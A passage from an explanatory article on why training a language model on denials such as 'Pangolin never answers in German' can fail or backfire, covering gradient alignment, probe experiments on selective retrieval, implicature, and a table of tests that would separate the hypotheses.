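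Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not establish why the alignment arises. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small random batches of text favours weights at which different batches produce similar updates, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. When the team increased the batch size, the effect of the tags shrank, and it nearly disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. But the model also performed worse on everything else, so the effect may have shrunk only because the model learned less well.

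The effect doesn't depend on knowing a language. It also appeared, more weakly, in a small model that the researchers trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits. Ordinary pretraining could therefore have taught models to treat "never" differently from "always" because the two words appear alongside different text elsewhere. For example, a novel that introduces a character who never drinks usually later shows him refusing a glass.

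If pretraining has done this well enough, Pangolin should answer in German less often. But the tag experiment shows a weaker result than this requires. Lower alignment makes a model learn less from a sentence, so it would ignore the denial. For the model to follow the denial, the gradients would have to point in opposing directions. Alignment is also closer to a measurement than to a cause, since researchers can use it to predict which way a step will move the model but not to explain why.

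### Selective retrieval

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' other hypothesis is about how a model uses what it has stored. In the first stage, the model might store reliable and unreliable definitions in slightly different ways, and learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones, because only those help it answer questions. It would then store new definitions with the same tags in the same two ways, and again retrieve mainly the reliable ones.

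The hypothesis allows two outcomes for Pangolin. If the model retrieves "never" together with "German", it can follow the denial. If it has learned that negated sentences seldom help it predict other text, it might store the sentence without using it, and Pangolin would use German at the baseline rate.

The researchers tested whether their model looks up the tag when it answers a question about an alias. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations as it answered, which tag the alias's definition had carried. With the usual word order (tag, alias, name), the probe did no better than chance, and it could not be used to detect whether the alias had been defined at all. This is evidence against such a lookup. The model still relied more on definitions with the reliable tag, so something else must produce that difference.

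The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, plausibly because of next-token training. When a definition starts with the alias, the model has to predict the tag from it, so training links the two. The model never has to make that prediction when the definition starts with the tag.

The probe succeeded with the order used in "Pangolin never answers in German", where "never" follows the name, and failed with the order used in "The following statement is false: Pangolin answers in German", where the warning comes first. A model may therefore retrieve a "never" more easily than a warning placed before the claim, which would help explain why warnings at the top of documents had so little effect. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

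Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider a narrower version, in which the model searches only where it stores reliable definitions and retrieves random noise for every other alias. They find this plausible, but are unsure why a probe would then fail to distinguish noise from a real definition. Retrieval and gradient alignment are compatible, since alignment would explain why training favours one kind of sentence, and retrieval how the model might store the result.

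### What a denial implies

People seldom deny what nobody expects, so a diner who is told that the soup contains no glass may start to worry that it does. A model that has learned this pattern from its pretraining text could likewise treat "Pangolin never answers in German" as evidence that Pangolin might answer in German. This is a conjecture, not an experimental finding.

Linguists call this type of inference an implicature. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) describes implicatures as inferences that an utterance suggests but that are not part of its literal meaning. A presupposition, by contrast, is something a sentence takes for granted, and it still holds when the sentence is negated. Both "Jo's cat yawned" and "Jo's cat didn't yawn" presuppose that Jo has a cat. A developer who writes that Pangolin "no longer answers in German" presupposes that it once did,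 which is a stronger hint than "never" would be.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 1% of chatbots are bilingual and answer in German 40% of the time, while the rest do so 0.1% of the time. On average, chatbots would then answer in German about 0.5% of the time. Suppose also that people are 50 times as likely to write "never answers in German" about a bilingual chatbot as about any other, perhaps because its owner has switched German off. The denial then raises the chance that the chatbot is bilingual from 1% to about 34%. A model that drew this inference but lost the denial itself would expect German about 13% of the time, up from 0.5%.

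A reader who also believes the denial expects no German at all. The implication can therefore raise the rate of German only if the model retains it but loses some of the denial's literal meaning. The rise should be largest for behaviours that nobody would otherwise expect, and small for German from a chatbot already known to be bilingual.

Many denials imply little beyond what they state, which weakens the implication account. Help pages routinely list what a product doesn't do, and a model may have learned not to read anything more into such lists. Implication would also be hard to distinguish from association, because both predict more German after a denial. A sentence that mentions German without giving a reason to expect it, such as "The magazine reviewed Pangolin and a German dictionary", could separate them. Association predicts a rise after this sentence too, while the implication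 account predicts little or none.

### Predictions that differ

The tests in the table use a chatbot that answers in German moderately often before training, except where the test varies how often it does.

| Explanation | Test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Compare denials with mentions that give no reason to expect German | German rises equally after both |
| General shift | Cancel the main direction in which training changed the activations | German returns to its baseline rate |
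| Representation | Train models that judge negated statements well and models that judge them badly on the same denials | German falls only in models that judge them well |
| Gradient alignment | Before training, measure whether the gradients of the denial and of a German reply point the same way | The answer predicts whether German rises or falls |
| Selective retrieval | Put the negation before the name in one set of documents and after it in another | German falls more when the negation comes after the name, and a probe on Pangolin's replies can detect the negation |
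| Implication | Deny German for a bilingual chatbot and for one that nobody would expect to speak it | German rises more for the chatbot that nobody would expect to speak it |
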